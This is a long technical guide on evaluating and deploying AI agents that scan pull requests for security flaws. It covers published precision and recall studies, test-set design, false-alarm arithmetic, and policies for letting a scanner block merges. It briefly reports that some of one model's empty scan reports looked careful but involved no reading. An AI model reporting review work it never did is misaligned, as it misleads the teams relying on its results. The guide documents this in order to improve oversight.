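GitHub's Security Lab had more success with agents alone, although it measured something different. Its agents scanned 40 repositories, mostly web applications with many users, and suggested 1,003 possible flaws. A second pass by the model kept 139, and removing duplicates left 91. People then checked these by hand, rejecting 20 as false and 52 as too minor to report, which left 19 serious flaws. So 78% of the 91 findings were real, but only about one in five was serious enough to report.

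One of the serious flaws shows that agents can find problems a simple rule would miss. In Outline, a program for sharing documents, the page for adding a group to a document checked whether the user could edit the document, when it should have checked whether the user could manage the document's members. An ordinary editor could therefore gain full control of a document by granting it to a group they belonged to. A rule that looked for missing permission checks would have passed this code because a check was present.

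### Review of Linux kernel patches

The largest public trial of an AI reviewer is on the Linux kernel. Sashiko, an open-source agent, reads proposed changes, called patches, and emails its comments to the developers. It reviews each patch from seven angles, including security, then merges duplicate findings and tries to remove false ones.

The Sashiko project tested its agent on bugs of all kinds, drawn from the latest 1,000 kernel commits marked as fixing an earlier mistake. Running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53.6% of them, according to the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*. Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, so the result suggests that an agent adds something to human review. The same page argues that this makes Sashiko in a sense better than people, but the test can't show how the two compare because it included none of the bugs that reviewers caught. Sashiko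 might have missed many of those.

The rate of false findings is disputed. The Linux Foundation puts it below 20%, based on limited manual checks. Wu and colleagues cite an evaluation of 48 review threads that found 16 incorrect reviews. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026) describes an argument over whether to make Sashiko mandatory for changes to the kernel's memory management. Andrew Morton, who supports making it mandatory, cites a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes objects that this rate is measured per review, not per comment.

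A tool can find a real bug in 60% of its reviews even if most of its comments are wrong. Suppose 10 reviews contain 5 comments each, and 6 of the reviews include one real bug. Only 6 of the 50 comments are right, or 12%. Sashiko's share of correct comments is probably much higher than that, but the 60% figure doesn't show what it is. Developers reply to only about a fifth of Sashiko's emails, according to Wu and colleagues, so many of its correct findings may also go unread.

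### What has changed since 2025

Some older results still in circulation describe products that have since changed greatly. In early 2025, Amro and Alalfi submitted seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code to Copilot's new review feature (*GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, 2025). The feature produced fewer than 20 comments, most of them about spelling and style. On WebGoat, a training application full of textbook vulnerabilities, it reviewed 1,011 files and pointed out one typing error.

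The 2025 test of Copilot was hard because the researchers put whole applications into single pull requests, which no reviewer handles well. But Copilot also missed an injection flaw in a collection of only nine files. Since then, GitHub has added groups of reviewers that check each other's findings and a separate security scan, and the models have changed even more. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on the current product, so its result isn't a sound basis for a decision about Copilot today.

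Later that year, Semgrep's security researchers checked every finding from two coding agents on 11 large Python web applications. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports that Claude Code found 46 real vulnerabilities with a precision of 14%, and Codex found 21 with a precision of 18%. Claude Code ran on Sonnet 4 and Codex on o4-mini, both much less capable than today's models.

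| Kind of flaw | Claude Code: real / reported | Codex: real / reported |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure direct object reference | 13 / 59 | 0 / 5 |
| SQL injection | 2 / 38 | 0 / 5 |
| Script injected into a web page | 12 / 74 | 0 / 28 |
| Unsafe file path | 5 / 36 | 8 / 17 |

Claude Code was better at spotting missing permission checks than at following data from a request to a database command, while the reverse is true of static analysis. In many of its false SQL injection findings, it suggested parameterizing queries that were already safe, which is harmless. Some of its other suggestions would have broken working code. The Claude Code scans cost $114 in total, or about $2.50 per real vulnerability, so the main expense was having experts sort through 445 findings.

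The precision figures from 2026 are far higher, at 78% for GitHub's agents and 80% for Claude Security. Better models explain only part of the improvement, because the figures also reflect different code and stricter filtering. Still, an agent whose findings are wrong six times out of seven is no longer typical.

The two catches that Anthropic published in August 2025 show what an agent can find, but they can't be used to calculate a rate without a count of misses or false findings. To spot the flaw in the internal tool's web server, a reviewer has to know how browsers behave. The server was supposed to accept connections only from the same computer, but an attacker could get around this with DNS rebinding, in which a malicious website changes the address behind its own name so that the victim's browser sends requests to the victim's own machine.

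### Which check suits which flaw

Agents do best with flaws that depend on what the code is for. In GitHub's trial, access-control problems made up 38 of the 139 findings that survived the second pass, more than the next two categories combined. Business logic had the highest survival rate, at 6 of 24 suggestions. The Airbnb study lists business logic among the flaws that all three of its models consistently missed. Both results can be true because GitHub counted how many suggestions held up, while Airbnb counted how many known flaws went unfound. Agents may be right fairly often when they suspect a business-logic flaw and still overlook most of them.

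Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* reports that agents struggled even with access control when the permission logic was spread across several files or the framework applied it automatically. If the billing website ran `require_customer` before every page in the folder, the export page would be safe without calling it, and an agent that missed this would report a false positive.

Older tools can often easily catch flaws that agents miss. Airbnb's researchers found three cases in which GPT-5.5 opened a file that loaded data through a call well known to let attackers run their own code, and reported nothing. A linter rule that matches the call would report it every time. None of Airbnb's agents could reliably recognise outdated packages, which dependency scanners are designed to find. The agents also lost track of data that passed through several services before doing harm.

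Little recent evidence favours agents for finding injection flaws. GitHub's agents flagged possible SQL injection nine times in 40 repositories and dropped all nine on the second pass, which may only mean that well-kept projects have few such flaws. Static analysis also misses many injection flaws, but developers can check and extend its lists of sources and sinks.

In systems code, logic errors are harder for agents to find than memory errors. The eight models in SecPRBench found an average of 73% of the memory errors and 52% of the logic errors. Recall also fell from about 70% when the cause of a flaw was in one file to under 40% when it was spread across five or more.

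| Kind of flaw | Best first check | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A call known to be dangerous | Linter | The same mistake in an unfamiliar form |
| Visitor's text reaching a database command | Static analysis | Routes missing from its rules |
| A forgotten ownership check | Scanning agent, then a custom rule | Checks that the framework applies elsewhere |
| A check on the wrong object | Scanning agent | Logic spread over many files |
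| A memory error in C or C++ | Scanning agent | Causes that span several files |
| A broken business rule | Code owner | Anything the owner has no time to think through |
| An outdated package | Dependency scanner | Flaws nobody has published |

Code owners appear only once in the table, but their reviews cover more than business rules. *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, a 2026 test of general code review, found that AI reviewers often comment on different aspects of a change than people do. A change may therefore still have problems that a code owner would normally look for, even when an agent flags nothing.

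### Repeatability, explanation and the rest

In Semgrep's 2025 trial, three identical scans of one application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. In Amro and Alalfi's study, Copilot made no comments on one project, then made 7 when asked again.

Newer products give more consistent results from run to run. In Semgrep's 2026 test, people confirmed 63 flaws that Multimodal had found and Claude Security had not, and 40 of the 63 turned up in all three runs. If all 63 were equally easy to find, each run would have about an 86% chance of finding any one of them, so a single scan would miss roughly one in seven. Some flaws are surely easier to find than others, so a single scan would find the easy ones nearly every time and the hard ones much less often.

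This variation also causes errors in tracking systems, many of which treat a finding as fixed when it disappears from the next scan. With an agent, the flaw may still be there, and the system will open a new ticket when a later scan finds it again. A team should close a finding only after a test or a person confirms the repair. It should also be wary of small differences between published scores, because both the Airbnb study and SecPRBench ran each agent only once per change. In the Airbnb study, a five-point difference amounts to just two pull requests.

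| | Linter | Static analysis | Code owner | Scanning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same findings each time | Same findings each time | Varies with attention and workload | Varies between runs |
| Explanation | Names the rule and the line | Lists the route from source to sink | Can discuss the change | Describes an attack, sometimes the wrong one |
| Speed | Seconds | Usually minutes | Often hours | About 1 to 21 minutes in SecPRBench |
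| Languages | Those it has rules for | Those it has rules and models for | Those the owner knows | Almost any, but few well tested |
| Auditability | Anyone can read and rerun the rule | Anyone can read and rerun the rule | A name and a decision | Needs a saved record of every step |

Explanation is the hardest row to judge, because an agent's report is easier to read than a list of data-flow steps but can still be wrong. Many of the access-control findings in Semgrep's 2025 trial looked correct until researchers tried them on a running application. GitHub's team found that even its agent's false positives had sound evidence behind them, and that some were wrong because the agent had overlooked one of several layers of login checks. A reader can't reliably tell such a report from a correct one without running a test, so the two-account test is worth the extra minutes.

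Agents have an advantage in language coverage because nobody has to write rules for each language first. *AI-Enhanced Static Code Analysis*, from the monitoring and security software vendor Datadog, lists 14 languages for the company's AI scanner, including less common ones such as Elixir and Dart. The list doesn't show how well the scanner works in each language. The tests in this section mostly cover C, C++, Rust and Python, so a team that writes Elixir would have to run its own.

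An auditor may later ask why a flawed change passed. If a static rule checked it, the team can rerun the same version on the same code to find out. Rerunning an agent may give a different answer, and the provider may have changed the model without changing its name, so the team needs a record of the original run. Airbnb saved every file its agents opened and every search they made. Its researchers learned from these records that 12 of Opus 4.7's empty reports, which looked no different from careful ones, involved no reading at all.

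Okta, which makes login software, also kept the full session of every agent and every step when it scanned its own code, according to its *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026). This isn't yet normal practice. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers and concluded that researchers had built security agents that could act, but whose behaviour no one could audit.

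### Combining rules and models

In the simplest hybrid, static analysis produces findings and a model filters them. Datadog's product works this way, with a model marking likely false positives after a scan and giving a short reason. For injection flaws, the model can also read related files first, so it could open `clean` and check whether it makes the text safe. A team can add notes about its own frameworks and safety checks.

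This design can save a lot of triage, but it can't find anything the rules missed. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, a perfect filter would have removed all of Semgrep's false positives but left its recall at 54%. A filter that sometimes dismissed a real flaw would have lowered recall. A filter also wouldn't catch the missing check in the invoice export, because static analysis never reports it.

Semgrep Multimodal instead splits the work between static analysis and a model. Static analysis traces where user input goes, whether or not the path looks dangerous, and picks out the few functions along the way. The model reads those functions and judges whether the permission check covers the object the code ends up using. Suppose a page confirms that a customer may see account 12, then deletes the invoice whose number is in the request. Static analysis can follow the invoice number to the database,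 but the model is needed to detect that the check covered the account and not the invoice. It can do so only if it is reading the right functions out of thousands.

In Semgrep's test, Multimodal had more than four times the recall of Claude Security on the same repositories. But the products also use different models and instructions, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from static analysis. A fair test would run the same model with and without the traced routes. Multimodal's lower precision also matters, since 43% of its findings were wrong.

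A model can also propose a flaw for ordinary software to confirm. ReproCue does this for the Linux kernel. One agent writes a program to trigger the reported bug, another prepares a suitable version of the kernel, and the result counts only if the kernel fails in the way the report described. The agents follow a fixed sequence of steps that the researchers derived from past bugs in the same part of the kernel. ReproCue confirmed 49 of 100 AI-generated bug reports. An earlier agent built for the same job confirmed 10, and a fuzzer, which runs code on many generated inputs, confirmed 9.

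Some of the other 51 reports may have been correct. Some bugs are hard to demonstrate because they need unusual hardware or exact timing, so a team that discarded every finding without a working demonstration would discard some real flaws. Flaws in web applications should be easier to demonstrate. The test for the invoice export, for example, needs only two accounts and one request.

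## How to test the scanner and decide when it may block a merge

The invoice export can be the billing team's first test case. The team has the pull request that introduced the flaw, a repaired version, and a clear account of what went wrong. With a few dozen such cases, the team can measure how many flaws its scanning agent misses before letting the agent block merges.

### Collecting the cases

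1. List the security flaws that developers have already fixed, using bug reports, outside testers' reports and incident records. Trace each flaw to the pull request that introduced it.
2. Restore the repository to its state just before that pull request and delete all later history. Block web access too, or the agent may simply look up the fix.
3. Make a second version of the pull request that includes the complete fix.
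4. Add a random sample of ordinary merged pull requests with no known flaw.
5. Write an answer key before running anything.
6. Run the agent at least three times on every pull request, with the settings it will have in daily use.
7. Score each kind of flaw separately.

Testing the scanner on fixed versions of the flawed code shows whether it is detecting the flaws or only responding to the topic. An agent that flagged every change involving permissions would catch all the access-control flaws in the test, but it would also flag the fixed versions.

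An answer key for the export page might look like this:

```
Case: invoice export (access control)
Flawed version: the page has no ownership check
Fixed version: the same page calls require_customer
Correct finding: one customer can export another's invoice
Evidence needed: the export function, and why it needs the check
Doesn't count: warnings about SQL injection or slow PDFs
```

An agent can block the right pull request for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with answer keys fixed before grading. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, blocked 24 of 31 vulnerable pull requests but identified the flaw in only 16. Where the flaw was a missing check, it blocked 9 of 14 and identified the flaw in 3. In one case, users could resume a saved run from someone else's project, and CodeRabbit blocked the change over an unrelated problem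 with displaying secrets. The paper also compares CodeRabbit with the researchers' own reviewer, but that comparison is less reliable than the gap between CodeRabbit's two scores because their reviewer had originally discovered 12 of the 31 flaws.

Few teams have 40 well-documented flaws. Chen and colleagues made extra test cases from published fixes. In 37, they removed a check that the fix had added, so the diff showed the deletion. In another 7, they applied most of the fix but left out one check. Their own reviewer identified all 37 flaws of the first kind but only 3 of the 7 of the second. A team that builds its test by deleting checks will therefore get an inflated score and should report those cases separately.

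The ordinary changes keep the test realistic, because most code has no flaw. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) describes a collection built on this principle, in which 263 of 13,326 functions (about 2%) are vulnerable. Someone should read each finding on a supposedly clean change before scoring it as a false positive, since the agent may have found a flaw that everyone missed.

The team should also set aside about half of its cases while it adjusts the agent's instructions. Otherwise it will tune the instructions to the flaws in its test cases, and the results will overstate how well the agent finds others.

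### Running the agent more than once

In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results over three identical runs. Similar totals can hide this inconsistency. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), Wu, Eykholt and colleagues scanned the same version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times. Each scan produced between 125 and 147 findings, but only 56 of the 243 different findings appeared in all ten scans.

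Real flaws tend to recur across repeated scans more consistently than false alarms do. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran several Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript applications and compared the results with a list from Snyk's own static analysis product. Of the 158 findings that matched the list, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 that did not match appeared only once.

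Agreement between runs still doesn't prove that a finding is real. In one of the Snyk applications, all 25 model runs reported SQL injection in a function that printed the query but never sent it to a database. In another, all 25 reported an injection that was probably real but missing from Snyk's list.

If the agent will scan each pull request once in daily use, the team should score it by its average result across repeated test runs. A flaw found in three runs out of five then counts as 0.6. Counting it as found because one run caught it would overstate how often a single scan will find it.

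The Snyk test also shows why an overall score isn't enough. The models found every SQL injection on the list and about half of the unsafe file paths. Depending on the model, they found 8% to 48% of the missing resource limits, which let one visitor exhaust the server.

The team should record the model, the exact instructions, the tools and the network access. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) includes most of these in its reporting checklist. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a later score changed because of the model or the setup.

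### Flaws the model may remember

Testing the scanner on well-known vulnerabilities from public projects may overstate how well it will do on new pull requests. These vulnerabilities are usually published with a description and a fix, which a model may have seen in training, so it could recall the answer without working it out. Test cases can also contain clues to the answer. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that features of some standard test cases let a model infer the kind of flaw without analysing the code.

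In the worst case, memorizing test cases can greatly inflate a model's scores. *RustMizan* (2026) deliberately trained models on the test cases, and their detection scores rose. Harmless changes to the code reduced the inflation in the score for locating faulty lines by up to 71 points.

Ordinary training is a much weaker exposure than that, and there is evidence that it matters less. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) found that models did not do measurably better on Linux kernel flaws from before 2025 than on later ones. About 84% of the cases that models could have seen showed no usable sign of memorization. *BenchChecker* (2026) notes that other recent security benchmarks also found limited effects, although in a popular test of general bug fixing, some models can name the file that needs fixing without seeing the repository's layout.

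So the inflation may be small, but a team can't know its size for a given model and set of flaws. Using flaws from the team's own private code largely avoids the problem. If the team has to use public flaws, it can follow *JavaVulBench* (2026), which asks users to report one score for all the flaws and another for those published after the model's training data ends.

### How little forty flaws prove

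Suppose the agent finds 28 of 40 known flaws, a recall of 70%. If those 40 are a fair sample of the flaws the team's developers introduce, the true recall could still be quite different. A standard way to express this is the 95% Wilson interval, where *k* is the number found and *n* the number tested:

```
(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)
```

For 28 out of 40, the interval runs from about 55% to 82%, so the agent might miss as few as 18% of flaws or as many as 45%. Another product that found 24 of the same 40 might be just as good, because a difference of four flaws is small enough to be due to chance.

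Scores for a single kind of flaw are even less precise. If 10 of the 40 are access-control flaws and the agent finds 7 of them, the interval is 40% to 89%. Finding 280 out of 400 would narrow it to between 65% and 74%, but hardly any team has 400 documented flaws.

Running the agent five times on each of the 40 flaws gives a better estimate of how it performs on those flaws, but adds little information about how it will perform on new ones, so the 200 runs are not equivalent to testing 200 different flaws.

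### How many alarms will be false

Besides recall, the team needs to know how often the agent's flags are correct. Developers will judge the agent mostly by this rate, which depends heavily on how often it flags clean changes. In an illustrative case, 2% of 3,000 pull requests contain a flaw, and the agent flags 70% of the flawed ones.

| | If it wrongly flags 3% of clean changes | If it wrongly flags 0.5% |
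|---|---|---|
| Flawed pull requests flagged | 42 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Clean pull requests flagged | 88 of 2,940 | 15 of 2,940 |
| Precision | 42 / 130 = 32% | 42 / 57 = 74% |

An agent that is right about 97% of clean changes sounds excellent, yet two-thirds of its alarms are false, because clean changes outnumber flawed ones by 49 to 1. In general, if *b* is the share of pull requests with a flaw, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of clean pull requests that the agent wrongly flags:

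```
precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)
```

Under this formula, precision falls when fewer pull requests contain flaws, so one team may like a scanner that another finds annoying. If only 0.5% of a team's pull requests contained a flaw, the better agent in the table would have a precision of 41% instead of 74%. To reach 90% precision in the original example, the agent could wrongly flag only about 5 of the 2,940 clean changes.

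For the same reason, precision from a test with equal numbers of flawed and clean changes is almost meaningless. With 40 of each, the worse agent in the table would have a precision of about 96%. The team should measure *r* and *f* in the test and then put its own estimate of *b* into the formula.

Measuring a small *f* takes many clean changes. If the agent wrongly flags none of 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% takes about 600 clean changes with no wrong flag. Chen and colleagues' reviewer wrongly blocked 4 or 5 of 50 fixed versions, depending on the model. These were harder than ordinary clean changes because they all involved security code, but a similar rate across a whole repository would reduce precision to about 15%.

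Published accuracy figures need the same scrutiny. In the illustrative example, a scanner that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. Datadog reports 99.3% accuracy for a tool that looks for deliberately malicious changes, but also gives a balanced accuracy of 93.5%, which averages the success rates on malicious and harmless changes. Given the 0.03% false positive rate that Datadog claims, the balanced figure implies that the tool could be missing up to 13% of malicious changes. That false positive rate is about 1 in 3,300, which is too low to measure on the "hundreds of PRs" in the accuracy test.

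### Why counting findings doesn't measure recall

A dashboard might show that the agent found 42 real flaws last month. Recall would be 70% if the code contained 60 flaws and 21% if it contained 200, but the dashboard would look the same in both cases. Cursor's dashboard shows findings, fixes and the share fixed, but not the flaws the agent missed.

Wu and colleagues scanned one version of Pillow ten times. Developers later disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities in that version. A typical scan produced more than 130 findings and included one of the 21. Most of the other vulnerabilities never reached the model, often because the system's rules didn't select the relevant code. More scans couldn't have found those.

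Once the agent is in use, a team can roughly estimate its recall from flaws found by other means. When a customer or outside tester reports a flaw, the team should find the pull request that introduced it and check what the agent reported at the time. The team can then add the case to its test.

### What developers do with AI comments

A correct finding is useless if the developer ignores it. Estimates of how often developers act on AI review comments vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

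Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied replies to CodeRabbit. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, counted comments that somebody had marked as resolved in Python projects. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) looked for later changes to the code. Two sellers of AI review have also published figures for their own products, in Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026) and Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?*

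| Source | Comments counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 31,073 CodeRabbit comments with a reply | 36% accepted, 56% rejected, the rest discussed |
| Cynthia and colleagues | 54,713 comments from three agents | Marked resolved: Copilot 73%, Cursor 67%, Codex 55% |
| *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* | Valid comments from several tools | 1% to 19% led to changes, against 60% for people's comments |
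| Kodus | 180,739 suggestions | 33% became code |
| Atlassian | Comments on readability, bugs and maintainability | 36% to 43% resolved |

These figures cover comments of all kinds, not just security findings. The 73% for Copilot is probably too high, because some repositories block merging while any comment is open, which gives developers a reason to click "resolve" whether or not they agree. The 36% for CodeRabbit may be too low, because only about 9% of its comments got a reply, and developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree than when they make the fix.

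Acceptance of suggestions seems to rise over time. Kodus reports that the share that became code rose from 25% to 48% in eight months, and Lin and colleagues also saw an increase. A team can reasonably expect to accept about a third to a half of suggestions at first, and should be concerned if its figure stays well below that.

Developers' reasons for rejecting comments are more useful than the rates. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions under unresolved comments. In 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional, and in 67 the agent was wrong. In another 114, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. Comments that included a ready-made code change were the most likely to succeed, while long ones did worse.

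*On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, 2026) found that as bots commented more on a pull request, the average quality of their comments fell and the pull request took longer to close. This doesn't show that the comments caused the delay, because difficult changes may both attract more comments and take longer.

### From silence to blocking

A team can give the agent authority in three stages, as Cursor did. The thresholds here are suggested starting points, and a bank may want stricter ones than a games studio.

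| | Silent running | Comments | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees findings | Security team | Developers too | Everyone, and the merge waits |
| Evidence for going further | At least 40 of 50 findings are real when checked by hand | For one kind of flaw, 9 in 10 findings are real and the fixed versions pass | Wrong blocks stay rare for three months, so the team may add another kind |
| Signs of trouble | Findings vanish on a rerun | Developers close comments without changing code | Overrides rise, or developers rerun the scan until it passes |
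| Appeal | The security team records why a finding is wrong | The developer gives a reason and the security team checks a sample | A security engineer on duty answers within an hour |
| Failed scan or spent budget | Log it and scan later | Post a notice that no scan took place | Send risky changes to a person |

Running the scanner silently provides the clean changes that the test set lacks. At 750 pull requests a week, the billing team would see 3,000 in four weeks. If it checks 50 findings and 45 are real, the confidence interval for precision is about 79% to 96%, which is high enough for the scanner to start commenting. The security team should still tell the developer about any serious flaw it confirms during this stage, so that the flaw doesn't reach customers.

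GitLab is sensibly cautious in the trial of its own review agent. A person must validate every finding, and nobody may block or escalate a change based on the agent's findings alone. Even so, the agent has blocked merges by accident, because its message announcing that a review has started opens a discussion, and GitLab's rules require developers to close every discussion before merging. A team should check for side effects like this before calling its scanner advisory.

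During the comment stage, the team needs to know why developers dismiss findings. Since August 2026, GitHub has let them close a Copilot comment as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". In its trial, GitLab uses labels such as "helpful" and "unhelpful", and doesn't count pull requests that nobody labels. Dismissals are only developers' opinions, so the security team should recheck some of them, especially those marked "Incorrect" within seconds.

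GitLab also sells an option between commenting and blocking. Its *MR Approval Policies Warn Mode (Beta)* describes a policy that posts a warning instead of requiring an approval. Developers can dismiss the warning with a reason, and GitLab records the dismissal. After a few weeks, the team can see how many merges the rule would have held up and decide whether to enforce it.

### Which flaws should block

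Blocking works best for kinds of flaw that the agent can prove, such as a missing ownership check demonstrated by a failing two-account test. A vague worry about business logic isn't a strong candidate. CodeRabbit advises against letting every security concern block a merge, even though it might be expected to favour giving AI review more power.

The agent's results on the fixed versions in the test matter most when deciding whether it may block a merge. If it blocks both a flawed change and its repair, the developer can't clear the block by fixing the code and has to get an override. The number of wrong blocks matters too. With the illustrative figures, wrongly flagging 3% of clean changes would hold up about 22 sound pull requests a week at the billing company, while a rate of 0.5% would hold up about 4.

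Some products need extra work before they can block a merge. Anthropic's Code Review always marks its check as neutral, which GitHub doesn't treat as a failure. A team that wants to block merges has to write a small job that reads the number of severe findings and fails if there are any. The team can then easily block merges for some findings and only comment on the rest.

Two companies have described what happened when they turned blocking on. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system of up to seven specialised agents, separate from the company's vulnerability scanner. One critical finding blocks the merge, but a single warning in an otherwise clean change doesn't. A human reviewer can force approval by commenting "break glass". In the first 30 days, people did so 288 times across 48,095 pull requests, or 0.6%.

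That figure can make the blocks look more accurate than they were, because most of the 48,095 merge requests were never blocked and so had nothing to override. If the system blocked 2,000, for example, people overrode about one block in seven. Cloudflare doesn't publish the number of blocks, or how many of the 288 overrides were for urgent repairs and how many were for wrong findings. The figure is also a poor measure of how well the security agent works, because that agent produced only 484 of roughly 7,400 critical findings, and the code quality agent produced most of the others. A team should divide overrides by blocks, separately for each kind of flaw.

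The trading company Deriv went further and blocks any confirmed security finding by default. According to Deriv's *Automated security code reviews with Claude Code and GitHub Actions*, anyone who bypasses a block must explain why in a comment, and these explanations help the system avoid repeating its mistakes. The first few weeks produced many false positives. Deriv says these have since dropped noticeably but gives no numbers. The early false positives aren't surprising, since Deriv's published instructions tell the agent to "flag everything suspicious", which suits a search for possible flaws much better than a decision to block a merge.

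Companies seem much less keen to write about turning blocking off again than about turning it on, so accounts like these probably make blocking look easier than it is. A team should decide in advance what would make it go back to comments. One reasonable rule is that if more than a quarter of the blocks for one kind of flaw turn out to be wrong in a month, the scanner only comments on that kind of flaw.

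### Overrides and reruns

An override should apply to one pull request, require a written reason, and come from someone other than the author. Cloudflare's agent treats a finding as resolved when a developer replies "won't fix". That is convenient for code quality suggestions, but it would let authors dismiss blocking security flaws in their own code.

Developers can get around a block by rerunning the scan until it comes back clean. If the agent catches a particular flaw in 70% of runs, and each run is independent, a developer who runs the scan three times has a 66% chance of getting at least one clean result. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the decision to block did change between two identical runs in up to 25% of cases. A clean rerun should therefore never lift a block by itself.

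### When the scan fails or the money runs out

A scan can end without a result because the model provider is down, the job takes too long, or the team has spent its budget. The check can then fail open, which lets the merge go ahead, or fail closed, which blocks it. If it failed open on every change, an attacker or an impatient colleague could merge unscanned code by making the scan crash, but if it failed closed on every change, an outage would block every merge.

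It is usually better to ask a person. According to its *Merge request approval policies*, GitLab requires approval by default when it can't evaluate a rule, though a team can change that. But the billing team gets 150 pull requests a day, and its reviewers can properly review only that many in a week. They should read the changes to logins, payments and permissions, let the others through, and scan the ones they let through as soon as the service returns.

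Qodex, a smaller vendor, lets customers block merges when it finds flaws above a chosen severity. But if a review fails to complete, Qodex returns a neutral result, so on GitHub the merge can proceed even with blocking turned on. A team that wants to block merges in that case needs its own job to detect the missing review.

Failing closed can also prevent a team from setting up the scanner. A draft report in GitLab's issue tracker describes a project with no scanning set up, where the security policy blocked every change without a scan, including the one that would have set up the scanning. An override for changes to the scanner's configuration, with a review by the security team, avoids this.

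To prevent some failures, Cloudflare stops a set of reviews after 25 minutes and switches to an older model from the same family when the usual one is overloaded. The older model may miss more, so a team that does the same should run its test on that model too. Cloudflare's developers were also cancelling healthy scans that looked frozen. Showing a message every 30 seconds that the model was still thinking almost entirely solved the problem.

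If the budget runs out before a scan, the tool should report it like any other failed scan. GitHub's AI Scan posts nothing when its budget runs out, and a developer could mistake this for a clean result. Qodex posts a notice that it skipped the review because of the plan limit. A team can also set an alert at 80% of the budget and reserve the rest for the riskiest folders.

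## How to keep scanning after the merge, and what it costs

Suppose a billing team started using an agent to scan pull requests this summer. The website's page for downloading receipts dates from 2019 and doesn't check that a receipt belongs to the customer requesting it. No pull request has changed that page since, so the agent hasn't scanned it, and any customer can still download anyone's receipts.

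Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, a scanner that runs more than 100 specialised agents. It found four critical flaws in existing Windows components, including the code that handles internet traffic. These flaws would let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine.

Harmless changes can also combine into a flaw. Say one developer makes the framework run `require_customer` before every page in `/billing/` and deletes the call from each page. Another developer moves the refund page from `/billing/` to `/support/` and keeps its call. Each pull request is safe against the version of the main code that the agent read. When both merge, Git applies the deletion to the moved file, which leaves the refund page with no check. A merge queue would catch this only if somebody had written a test for that page.

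Models also improve, as the SecPRBench results showed, so code that passed last year is worth scanning again. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the programming language Go, points out that attackers can run the same models as defenders. If the argument is right, an old flaw becomes more dangerous with each model release, even if nobody changes the code.

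### The first full scan

Cursor runs an agent called Vuln Hunter on its existing code. According to McPeak, it divides the code into logical segments and searches each one. Cursor's security team triages the findings and usually fixes them, often by having a coding agent open the pull request.

Scanning itself can be quick. In August 2026, the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees hundreds of open-source projects, scanned 230 repositories in three days with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) explains that outsiders were already sending its projects AI-written vulnerability reports, many of them useless. The foundation preferred to run the scans itself, with threat models that would make the results worth reading. In September it was still passing findings to the projects, and fixes were under way.

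Claude Security begins each project with a full scan, which takes several minutes to several hours. It drafts a threat model from the code, and the team corrects the draft. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* recommends limiting the scan of a very large repository to chosen folders. The agent can still read the rest for context. A team can also add a second repository for context only. The billing team, for example, might scan the website and add the login service, which the agent could read without reporting flaws in it.

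The threat model affects which old findings rank highest. In *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes the security director of Vanta, a customer. Vanta wrote its own risk policy into the threat model, focusing on what outsiders can reach, and the findings then matched the company's priorities.

GitHub released repository scans in public preview in October, with a standard and a deep option. Anyone with write access can start a standard scan of the latest code on the main branch. GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026) says the agent concentrates on the code most likely to contain vulnerabilities and works within a fixed time budget. This keeps the cost down, but a clean result may cover only the files the agent read. The scan includes languages that CodeQL supports, so it could examine the Python receipts page, which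 AI Scan for pull requests would skip. Deep Scan is meant for releases and audits, according to Pogorelec.

Before starting a full scan, a team should decide who will triage the findings. It can scan the billing folder first and deal with those results before scanning the rest. A list of real, unfixed flaws is useful to an attacker, so few people should have access to it.

### Rescans and daily checks

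After the first scan, Claude Security regularly checks for new commits and scans the changes, but not on a fixed schedule. On GitHub, someone has to start each repository scan, so the team needs a reminder or a line in its release checklist.

Both arrangements still need full rescans. A continuous scan starts from code changes, so a better model might never look at the 2019 receipts page unless someone asks it to. Even the same model may find something new on a second run. It seems reasonable to run a full rescan after each major model release and before each major release of the website.

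A different routine starts from what must stay true. Cursor's Invariant Sentinel runs every day against a list of security and compliance properties. For the billing website, the list might be:

```
1. A customer can see only their own invoices, receipts and refunds.
2. Visitors' text reaches the database only as a query parameter.
3. Logs never contain passwords or access keys.
4. Only the payments service can read card details.
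```

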